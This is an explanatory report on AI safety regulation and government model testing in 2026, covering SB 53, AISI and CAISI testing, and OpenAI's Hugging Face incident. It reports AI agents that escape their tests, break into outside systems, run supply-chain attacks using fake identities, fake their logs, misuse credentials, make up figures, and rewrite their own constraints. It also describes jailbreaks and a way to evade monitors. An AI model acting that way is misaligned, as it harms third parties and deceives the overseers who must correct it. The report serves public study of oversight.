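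Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules, demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to add safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model. By early December it had held those powers for only four months. Its best-known actions on generative AI, including its case over Grok's images, rest on other rules, so they don't show whether it will enforce a developer's own framework. Because developers send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office privately, the Office could also be getting developers to make changes that outsiders never hear about.

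### What changed in the documents

Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's missing one for Grok 4 would have violated SB 53. A large developer now has to publish its risk summaries no later than the day it deploys a model. The law counts giving outsiders a model to use as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer probably couldn't delay the summaries by calling a public launch "experimental."

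SB 53 also requires frameworks to cover internal use, which is useful because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. But the law doesn't specify what a framework must promise. A developer can set its thresholds high, and it doesn't have to pause or hire an outside evaluator. It can also leave out any promise that evaluators will be independent, as all 12 frameworks graded by SaferAI did. Anthropic's provision for published outside reviews goes further than the law requires.

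It is harder to tell whether the law improved the rest of the content. Meta's fuller framework helped raise its grade in the AI Safety Index, but xAI's and OpenAI's grades fell over the same period, and the index covers much more than frameworks. A better test would apply the same criteria to each company's framework from before and after the deadline, then compare the changes with those at developers too small to be subject to the law.

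A developer can also keep its ambitious promises separate from its legally binding ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. It removed the pause pledge from that policy eight weeks after the law took effect. The reasons it gave had nothing to do with SB 53, and the timing doesn't show that the law played a part. Still, the law gives any developer's lawyers a reason to advise keeping such a pledge out of the binding document. But it also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, including in a voluntary policy.

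### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without the safeguards that the framework required at that level. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) explains that these safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

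OpenAI said it had complied because, in its reading, the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, but that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

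Ambiguity helps OpenAI more against some charges than others. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but it has no such excuse for failing to follow a framework. The attorney general would first have to prove what the framework required, though, and vague wording makes that harder. Developers that want to avoid penalties therefore have a reason to write vaguely. A court could remove that reason by interpreting unclear promises against the company that drafted them, but no court has yet had the chance.

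The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action under SB 53 appears to have followed. California sued OpenAI in November over the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's unfair-competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both claims rest on more general laws that the state could have used without SB 53.

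### A break-in that the law did not make reportable

The same incident showed how little California's reporting rule covers. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. It had killed or injured no one, and nobody suggested the damage approached $1bn.

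KQED says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but in the enacted text the exclusion applies only to the part of the definition that deals with deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, unless this happened in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Later in August, after the official spoke, METR reported that some of the models had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI therefore arguably should have reported the incident, although the state would have to show that the risk of catastrophe had risen materially.

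Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He was running for Congress on his record at the time, but the text of the vetoed bill supports his claim. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 also covered more incidents before legislators narrowed it.

On 21 August OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to widen SB 53, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Its earlier position on SB 53 was less clear than Constantin's description of a law that OpenAI once opposed. OpenAI's leaders had fought SB 1047, but in a letter to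 the state in August 2025, OpenAI (2025) mainly asked California to avoid duplicating European and federal requirements.

The request would fill part of the gap. OpenAI proposed to define a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition fits the attack on Hugging Face almost exactly. It would probably exclude another of OpenAI's incidents that summer, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. It would also exclude a model that took over OpenAI's systems without touching anyone else's.

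OpenAI made its proposal ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year. A detailed study of SB 53 in November still listed better incident reporting as something California had to arrange, so the amendment doesn't seem to have passed. OpenAI doesn't need a new law to monitor its own models, so its request is better evidence that it wants rivals to carry the same burden than that it is working on safety, though this isn't a reason to reject the proposal.

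### Who verifies

The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The objection still held at the August hearing, where Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". According to the lawyers Hirst and Hossain, the attorney general has planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires should help with investigations but wouldn't give the state routine inspections.

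*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a first step. Governments risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. According to the report, SB 53 eases this problem by producing evidence for later rules. But California still has to build up the organisations that evaluate models and assess developers' claims, and make sure that officials hear enough about serious incidents. It also needs a plan for AI that automates AI research. The report leaves practical decisions to the state, such as how much detail a framework must contain and which incident reports to prioritise.

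The report discloses that three of its contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in its findings. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The report's criticism is hard to dismiss as self-serving, since stricter checks would make more work for all three organisations.

California's attorney general can sue developers, much as Gujarat's regulator could shut down plants, but the state still gets most of its information from the developers. Wiener expects the audits he dropped to return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

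### Paperwork, large firms and a patchwork of states

SB 53 is open to the criticism that disclosure laws produce paperwork, because nearly everything it requires is a document and it sets no minimum standard for the content. But the Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published both a framework and a report on the model, which anyone could compare. Before 2026, the group could have accused OpenAI of breaking its word but not the law. The documents are useful if someone reads them critically and can act on what they find, but so far only the critical reading has clearly happened.

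Another objection is that safety rules protect large companies from small ones. SB 53 as it stands largely avoids this through its $500m revenue threshold. A developer below the threshold that trains a very large model has to publish basic facts about it and report incidents, but doesn't need a framework. The objection has more force against the European rules, which have no such exemption. It would also apply more strongly in California if the state adopted OpenAI's proposal for every frontier developer. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that its own stronger security had taken "substantial engineering work", which a new competitor might struggle to match. But exempting small developers is risky, because their models can be dangerous too. The legislature acknowledged this in SB 53 and said that it might need further laws.

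Developers also complain that each state could write different rules. So far the states have mostly copied one another. SB 53 has inspired similar measures in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie report. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 overrides new city and county rules on catastrophic risk, and lets the state accept a federal incident report instead of a state one if the federal standard is at least as strict. CX Today's *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* reports that OpenAI now argues for a common framework that can still become stricter, writing that harmonisation "does not mean freezing safety requirements in place".

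### Campaigning to remove the threat

A developer facing a new law can comply with it, produce a document that seems to comply, or try to get rid of the law. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but rejected it in July. The next month Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns for a single national policy, launched with more than $100m from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act. In December President Trump signed an executive order that discourages states from regulating AI.

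Campaigning against state laws can be rational for a company that considers only money. Suppose state laws will cost a developer $60m a year, and a $10m campaign has a one-in-four chance of removing them for a year. The expected saving is $15m, which is more than the campaign costs. The campaign does not make any model safer, and if it succeeds, it removes the penalty that might have persuaded the developer to buy safeguards.

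Supporting a national law isn't always an attempt to escape regulation. Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they didn't regret opposing it, and Khanna wants a federal body to regulate how developers train their models. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules while also backing four Californian bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard, but he objects to the federal government telling states not to pass laws when it passes none of its own.

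## Government testers and the flaws they report before release

California gets most of its information about AI models from the companies that make them. The British and American governments also employ specialists to test the models directly, often before release. If a tester finds a flaw that the developer missed, the developer can fix it before a criminal exploits it. This works best when the fix is cheap and the developer would bear much of the loss from an attack.

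### Testing by consent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in November 2023, had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. Its American counterpart is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, formally established it in February 2024, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The American institute's first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic let it test the companies' models, research them and suggest ways to make them safer, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*.

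Both institutes depend on the developers' consent. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI access to unreleased models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently renegotiated their own agreements. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then. Developers sometimes give it versions with weaker safeguards so it can see what a model can do without them. SecureWorld writes that every major American developer now takes part, but Meta is not among the five companies it names.

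The institutes can test a model without permission if anyone can download its weights, and in July 2026 they jointly assessed one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3. Developers of other models can stop cooperating if they dislike the results. The European Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself since August 2026, but the British and American testers work under voluntary agreements that do not let them hold back a release.

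Developers also influence what the public learns. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually grant outside assessors access to private information through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. They add that developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that until December 2025 the institute shared its results mainly within government and with the companies. It has since published more about named models. When it publishes nothing about a model, outsiders cannot tell whether it tested the model or what it found.

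AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. These two purposes can conflict. A developer will probably show more to a tester it trusts not to embarrass it, but then its customers and rivals learn less about its weaknesses.

### Flaws that OpenAI fixed

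The best-documented fixes are in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and kept testing it after its release in July 2025. It found two security flaws that, in some circumstances, would have let a skilled attacker take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, then found an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

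The repair was quick, but customers were already using the product when CAISI found the flaws. OpenAI does not say whether CAISI tried the attack again after the fix.

From May 2025, AISI's specialists attacked the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people misuse biology. When AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard and AISI attacked again. The teams met roughly once a week. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, its internal rules, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

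By the time GPT-5 came out in August, AISI had submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI changed the product in response to some and corrected its policy enforcement in response to others. It also retrained some of the classifiers that screen conversations. OpenAI does not say how long each fix took. According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end of the testing, anyone developing a universal attack would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished.

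This work does well on the tests of real effort because outsiders measured the change, OpenAI spent engineers' time on special versions for them, and no law required any of it. The link between pressure and response is also unusually clear, because OpenAI was fixing flaws that a named tester had reported. OpenAI might have found some of these flaws anyway, since it and its other partners spent more than 5,000 hours testing the same kind of safeguard.

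Most of the detail comes from OpenAI, which has a reason to present the work as a success. But NIST also credits CAISI's research with concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic, and CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that government researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities at both companies. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a similar arrangement, in which both institutes tested its systems at various stages of development. Like the companies, the institutes have an interest in showing that this work is useful.

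### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. An expert defeated the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second model's took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

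AISI attributes this kind of progress to developers adding layers of protection and working harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks. It also used data from a public competition to check whether more capable models are naturally harder to trick. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, which supports AISI's view that safeguards are strong mostly where developers have put effort into them.

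The 40-fold figure is weaker evidence that developers in general are trying harder, because it compares only two models and AISI does not name them. If different companies made them, part of the gap may be due to one company being more careful than the other. AISI also found such gaps among very recent models, some of which fell to basic attacks that anyone could look up, while others withstood specialists for many hours.

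Protection also varied by subject within a single model. AISI usually found it much easier to get dangerous answers on subjects other than biology, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. AISI suggests that biological misuse may be easier to block because fewer honest users ask similar questions. Government testers, and developers in their safety frameworks, have also paid a lot of attention to biological weapons, so outside pressure may have helped steer effort there. Models with downloadable weights were the hardest to protect, because users can easily remove the safeguards and the developer cannot fix copies it no longer controls.

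AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The British government acknowledged this in its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and said that "huge strides are being made". AISI did not name the models, so the developers with weak safeguards suffered no damage to their reputations.

Later results do not clearly continue the trend. In 2026 AISI needed about six hours to get past the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and obtained dangerous answers to every malicious prompt it had prepared, according to Digital Today. The earlier seven-hour result came from a test on a different subject, so the two times are not directly comparable. In February 2026 AISI also described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers acquire similar tools, the time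 an expert needs to break a model's safeguards will be a less useful measure of its safety.

### Agents that targeted real people

On 21 July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had examined tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defines cheating as any prohibited or out-of-scope action that a model takes to reach its goal.

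A week later, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The institute had been running agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the agents have to break into. It ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an existing one. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to test the models' full capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet.

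| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the volunteer in charge to accept the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

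Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs, but those runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol also reused a credential that another company's agent had left in public. One agent's behaviour can therefore lead to more than one of the counted incidents, so the figures are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave on its own.

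AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means, although other agents broke the rules even with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice it for three days because it had no system for watching these tests as they ran. It admitted it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved. AISI promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and a search of past tests for similar behaviour, and planned to have METR review the incident independently. In October it published updates on its security changes and on why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

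The developers' first responses were mostly about the test. Anthropic opened its own investigation and pointed out that the instructions set no specific limits on internet use and that the conditions did not represent any product it sells, according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deceived cybersecurity tests*. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, and what should make a tester stop. It also disclosed that another testing partner, Irregular, had accidentally connected a test to the internet, and that an OpenAI model then broke into a real website.

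Better test conditions would prevent a repeat but would not change how the models behave. In Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said the episode suggested Anthropic had less control over its models than it thought. Ordinary customers do not get these versions, as the companies say, but anyone who defeats a product's classifiers gets something closer to what AISI was testing.

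### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

AISI next tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, again turning off the cyber classifiers but this time using a simulation that could not touch live systems. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people will install) in 29.2% of runs, although the software was outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

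The institute also tried the remedy that the July incident seemed to call for, rewriting the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Unlike the older models, it often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably wasn't written by a human.

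AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of these results. A model that notices signs of a simulation might attack because it infers that nobody can get hurt, or hold back because it infers that someone is watching, so the true rate of attacks could be lower or higher. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in an isolated test environment identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was. Earlier, an automated search of more than 2,700 test records found no model reasoning openly about underperforming on purpose, but in a few cases models noticed the test and behaved differently.

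The institute reuses what it learns from real incidents when it designs tests, and thinks it can expand this approach substantially. It concedes that this will not find kinds of failure that nobody has seen before, and calls finding them an urgent, unsolved problem.

OpenAI's own tests were much more favourable to Astra. In its system card, OpenAI reports that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Both sets of results could be accurate. Astra may usually respect limits during ordinary coding but break them in a difficult hacking exercise. It is also more capable than Sol, so it may complete attacks that Sol would start but not finish.

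OpenAI released Astra with safeguards designed to block such attacks, and says it is monitoring widely for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* treats both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as dangers that its safeguards must cover. AISI agrees that the standard safeguards are meant to stop this behaviour, but warns that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models improve. Repeating the simulation with the safeguards on would show how much they help.

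### Release before the results

Independent tests make a developer's claims more believable, but the developer can choose which results to advertise. According to the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI said in its launch announcement that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The announcement left out the outside testers' findings of simulated attacks and fake identities. OpenAI disclosed those findings in the system card, but far fewer people read a system card than a launch announcement. AISI published its own account on 28 September, after the release.

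The same sequence happened again with a later model. AISI spent five months building its hardest cyber range, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's article *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI published these results on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

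OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the released product has stricter safeguards and requires extra checks before users get wider access to its cyber abilities, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's own caveats that no human defenders were watching the network, some standard protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

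A developer cannot respond to a result like this with a patch, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent, because the ability to break into networks also helps honest security teams find weaknesses. It has to decide who may use that ability and under what restrictions. Potential victims also need to know about such results. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by urging organisations to reconsider their defences and treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. By then, GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market for two weeks.

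## The Hugging Face break-in and the pressure on OpenAI that followed

AISI found no evidence that its runaway agents had caused real harm, but between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, without the safeguards it puts on its products. It had tried to cut the test off from the internet, but the agents found a way out and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

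The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. A Hugging Face employee who investigated the attack said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reports. Many of the agents were stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were ones that none of the company's models had ever solved. Some agents recognised that the attack was unauthorised and refused to take part.

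OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' traffic knocked out an internal service. The security team rebuilt it without understanding what the agents had been using it for, and testing resumed.

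Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

### Four months of pressure and response

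| Date in 2026 | Outside OpenAI | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | |
| 19–21 July | | Traces the attack to its own agents, restricts risky work and tells the public |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses break-ins by its models | |
| 7 August | | Slows work on its next model, Astra, because of its hacking ability |
| 18 August | | Announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
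| 24–26 August | Alabama's attorney general sends a subpoena; METR and Redwood publish their report | Publishes its own technical report |
| 28 August | | Restarts its largest training run |
| 3 September | | Starts releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 4–5 September | Researchers reveal that agents took over a German wiki | Admits that it did not disclose this and promises new disclosure rules |
| 9 September | Senator Richard Blumenthal demands answers | |
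| 16 September | | Publishes its disclosure framework |
| 20 September | | Pauses training again after another escape |
| 28 September | | Shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, according to press reports |
| 1 October | | Resumes training |
| 16 November | California sues | Says the state is singling it out |

Some of the pressure came from people who work in AI. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that, according to the head of one software company, researchers inside the labs were worried because the problem had turned out to be older and more widespread than they first thought. By 19 August there was also a staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which all the leading companies had signed together, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The companies' involvement makes it hard to tell how much the letter put pressure on managers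 to change and how much it expressed what they already wanted to say.

Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking for a list of every incident in which the company's agents had escaped and acted without permission (Blumenthal, 2026). He also asked whether OpenAI had denied outside investigators any information or rejected any advice from its safety committee. A letter from one senator carries no penalty, but Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry the same week. On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI developers. Axios reported that this investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

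### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

Immediately after the discovery, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each project before letting it restart. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it was bringing in strict controls "at the cost of research velocity".

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. That pause lasted two weeks and was over by the time OpenAI announced it on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests were going ahead by then, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. If the hold began when OpenAI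 traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, it lasted 39 days.

The second pause was shorter but covered more. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and running them internally with tools. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, so outsiders had no way of knowing about it for three weeks.

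The two pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year, and some work continued during the first. OpenAI says that its new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not put a price on them. Its most useful figure is for the automated systems that now monitor its more capable models during training and tests that involve tools. These systems use roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor. OpenAI has to keep paying for that computing power for as long as it keeps the policy, so the monitoring is better evidence of lasting effort than a pause is.

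OpenAI also delayed Astra, a model that took no part in the break-in. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later confirmed that Astra had reached that level, judged its safeguards sufficient and began the release 27 days after the first announcement. The voluntary framework did slow OpenAI down, but the company alone decided when to speed up again.

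On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Giving up a nearly finished product could have cost OpenAI more than either pause, but no estimate of the lost sales is public. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the gap in its product line was brief.

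Almost all of this account comes from OpenAI. No outside body has confirmed when the pauses began and ended, what they covered or why GPT-6.1 Astra failed. Outsiders have checked some of OpenAI's security. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported weaknesses they had found in a separate pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

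### How the public learned of each incident

OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating.

OpenAI behaved differently when the victim was DSEwiki, a dormant German site for software developers. From 24 May, OpenAI's agents used the site to share answers to their tasks and ways of escaping their test environments. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 of the agents' posts there. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), someone using OpenAI's office network had visited the wiki on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the episode 75 days after the posts stopped and one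 day after the researchers published.

OpenAI said it had treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developer intended, mainly as a research topic to cover in papers and system cards. That makes some sense for minor cheating, which researchers do study this way, but the wiki belonged to someone else, and the agents kept posting while a moderator deleted their posts. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages, only after outsiders had reported it.

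The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack could not have found the wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis details how the agents worked together, but that window excludes the missed warnings of May and June and most of the week that the agents spent attacking OpenAI's own network. OpenAI disclosed both in its own report, but readers have only the company's account of the period in which its staff could have prevented the attack.

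Other developers had incidents of their own:

- Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, after an internal review, that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.
- Meta had reported by 10 August that one of its models had escaped in a similar way during internal testing.
- Google's case became known after a newspaper report.

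The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* points out that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened. Anthropic's incidents began three months before the Hugging Face attack, but it disclosed them nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The attack probably prompted Anthropic to check its old records, or to publish what it found in them. A late disclosure doesn't prove that a company hid an incident, because the company may not have looked for it earlier. If the publicity made companies look, it did some good.

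### OpenAI's new disclosure rules

On 16 September, OpenAI followed up on the promise it had made after the wiki story by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six incident reports. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. In one case, a model searched for other people's access keys and used them without permission to look for earnings figures, then made the figures up when it could not find them. In another, an unreleased model rewrote the summaries it used to continue its work so that it would disregard its normal constraints. The oldest case dated from October 2025, almost a year before the reports were published.

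Any OpenAI employee can now flag an incident, which safety and alignment staff investigate before deciding whether to publish. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. More complex cases, which outsiders most need to hear about, have no deadline, and OpenAI says the Hugging Face break-in would have been one of them.

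The framework is still an improvement on waiting for the next system card. The six reports are embarrassing, and no law required OpenAI to publish them. But researchers can't use reports that OpenAI selects to work out how often its models misbehave, and the company warns against trying. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing American transparency laws would not cover these events and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits". OpenAI had already asked California to widen SB 53.

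### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sent OpenAI a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026); another account dates the subpoena to October. He sued on 16 November. The state says that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. Its examples include an intrusion in June into non-public data on Australian government websites. The state also calls the testing a public nuisance, arguing that unsafe tests endanger businesses, public bodies and internet users more than they benefit society.

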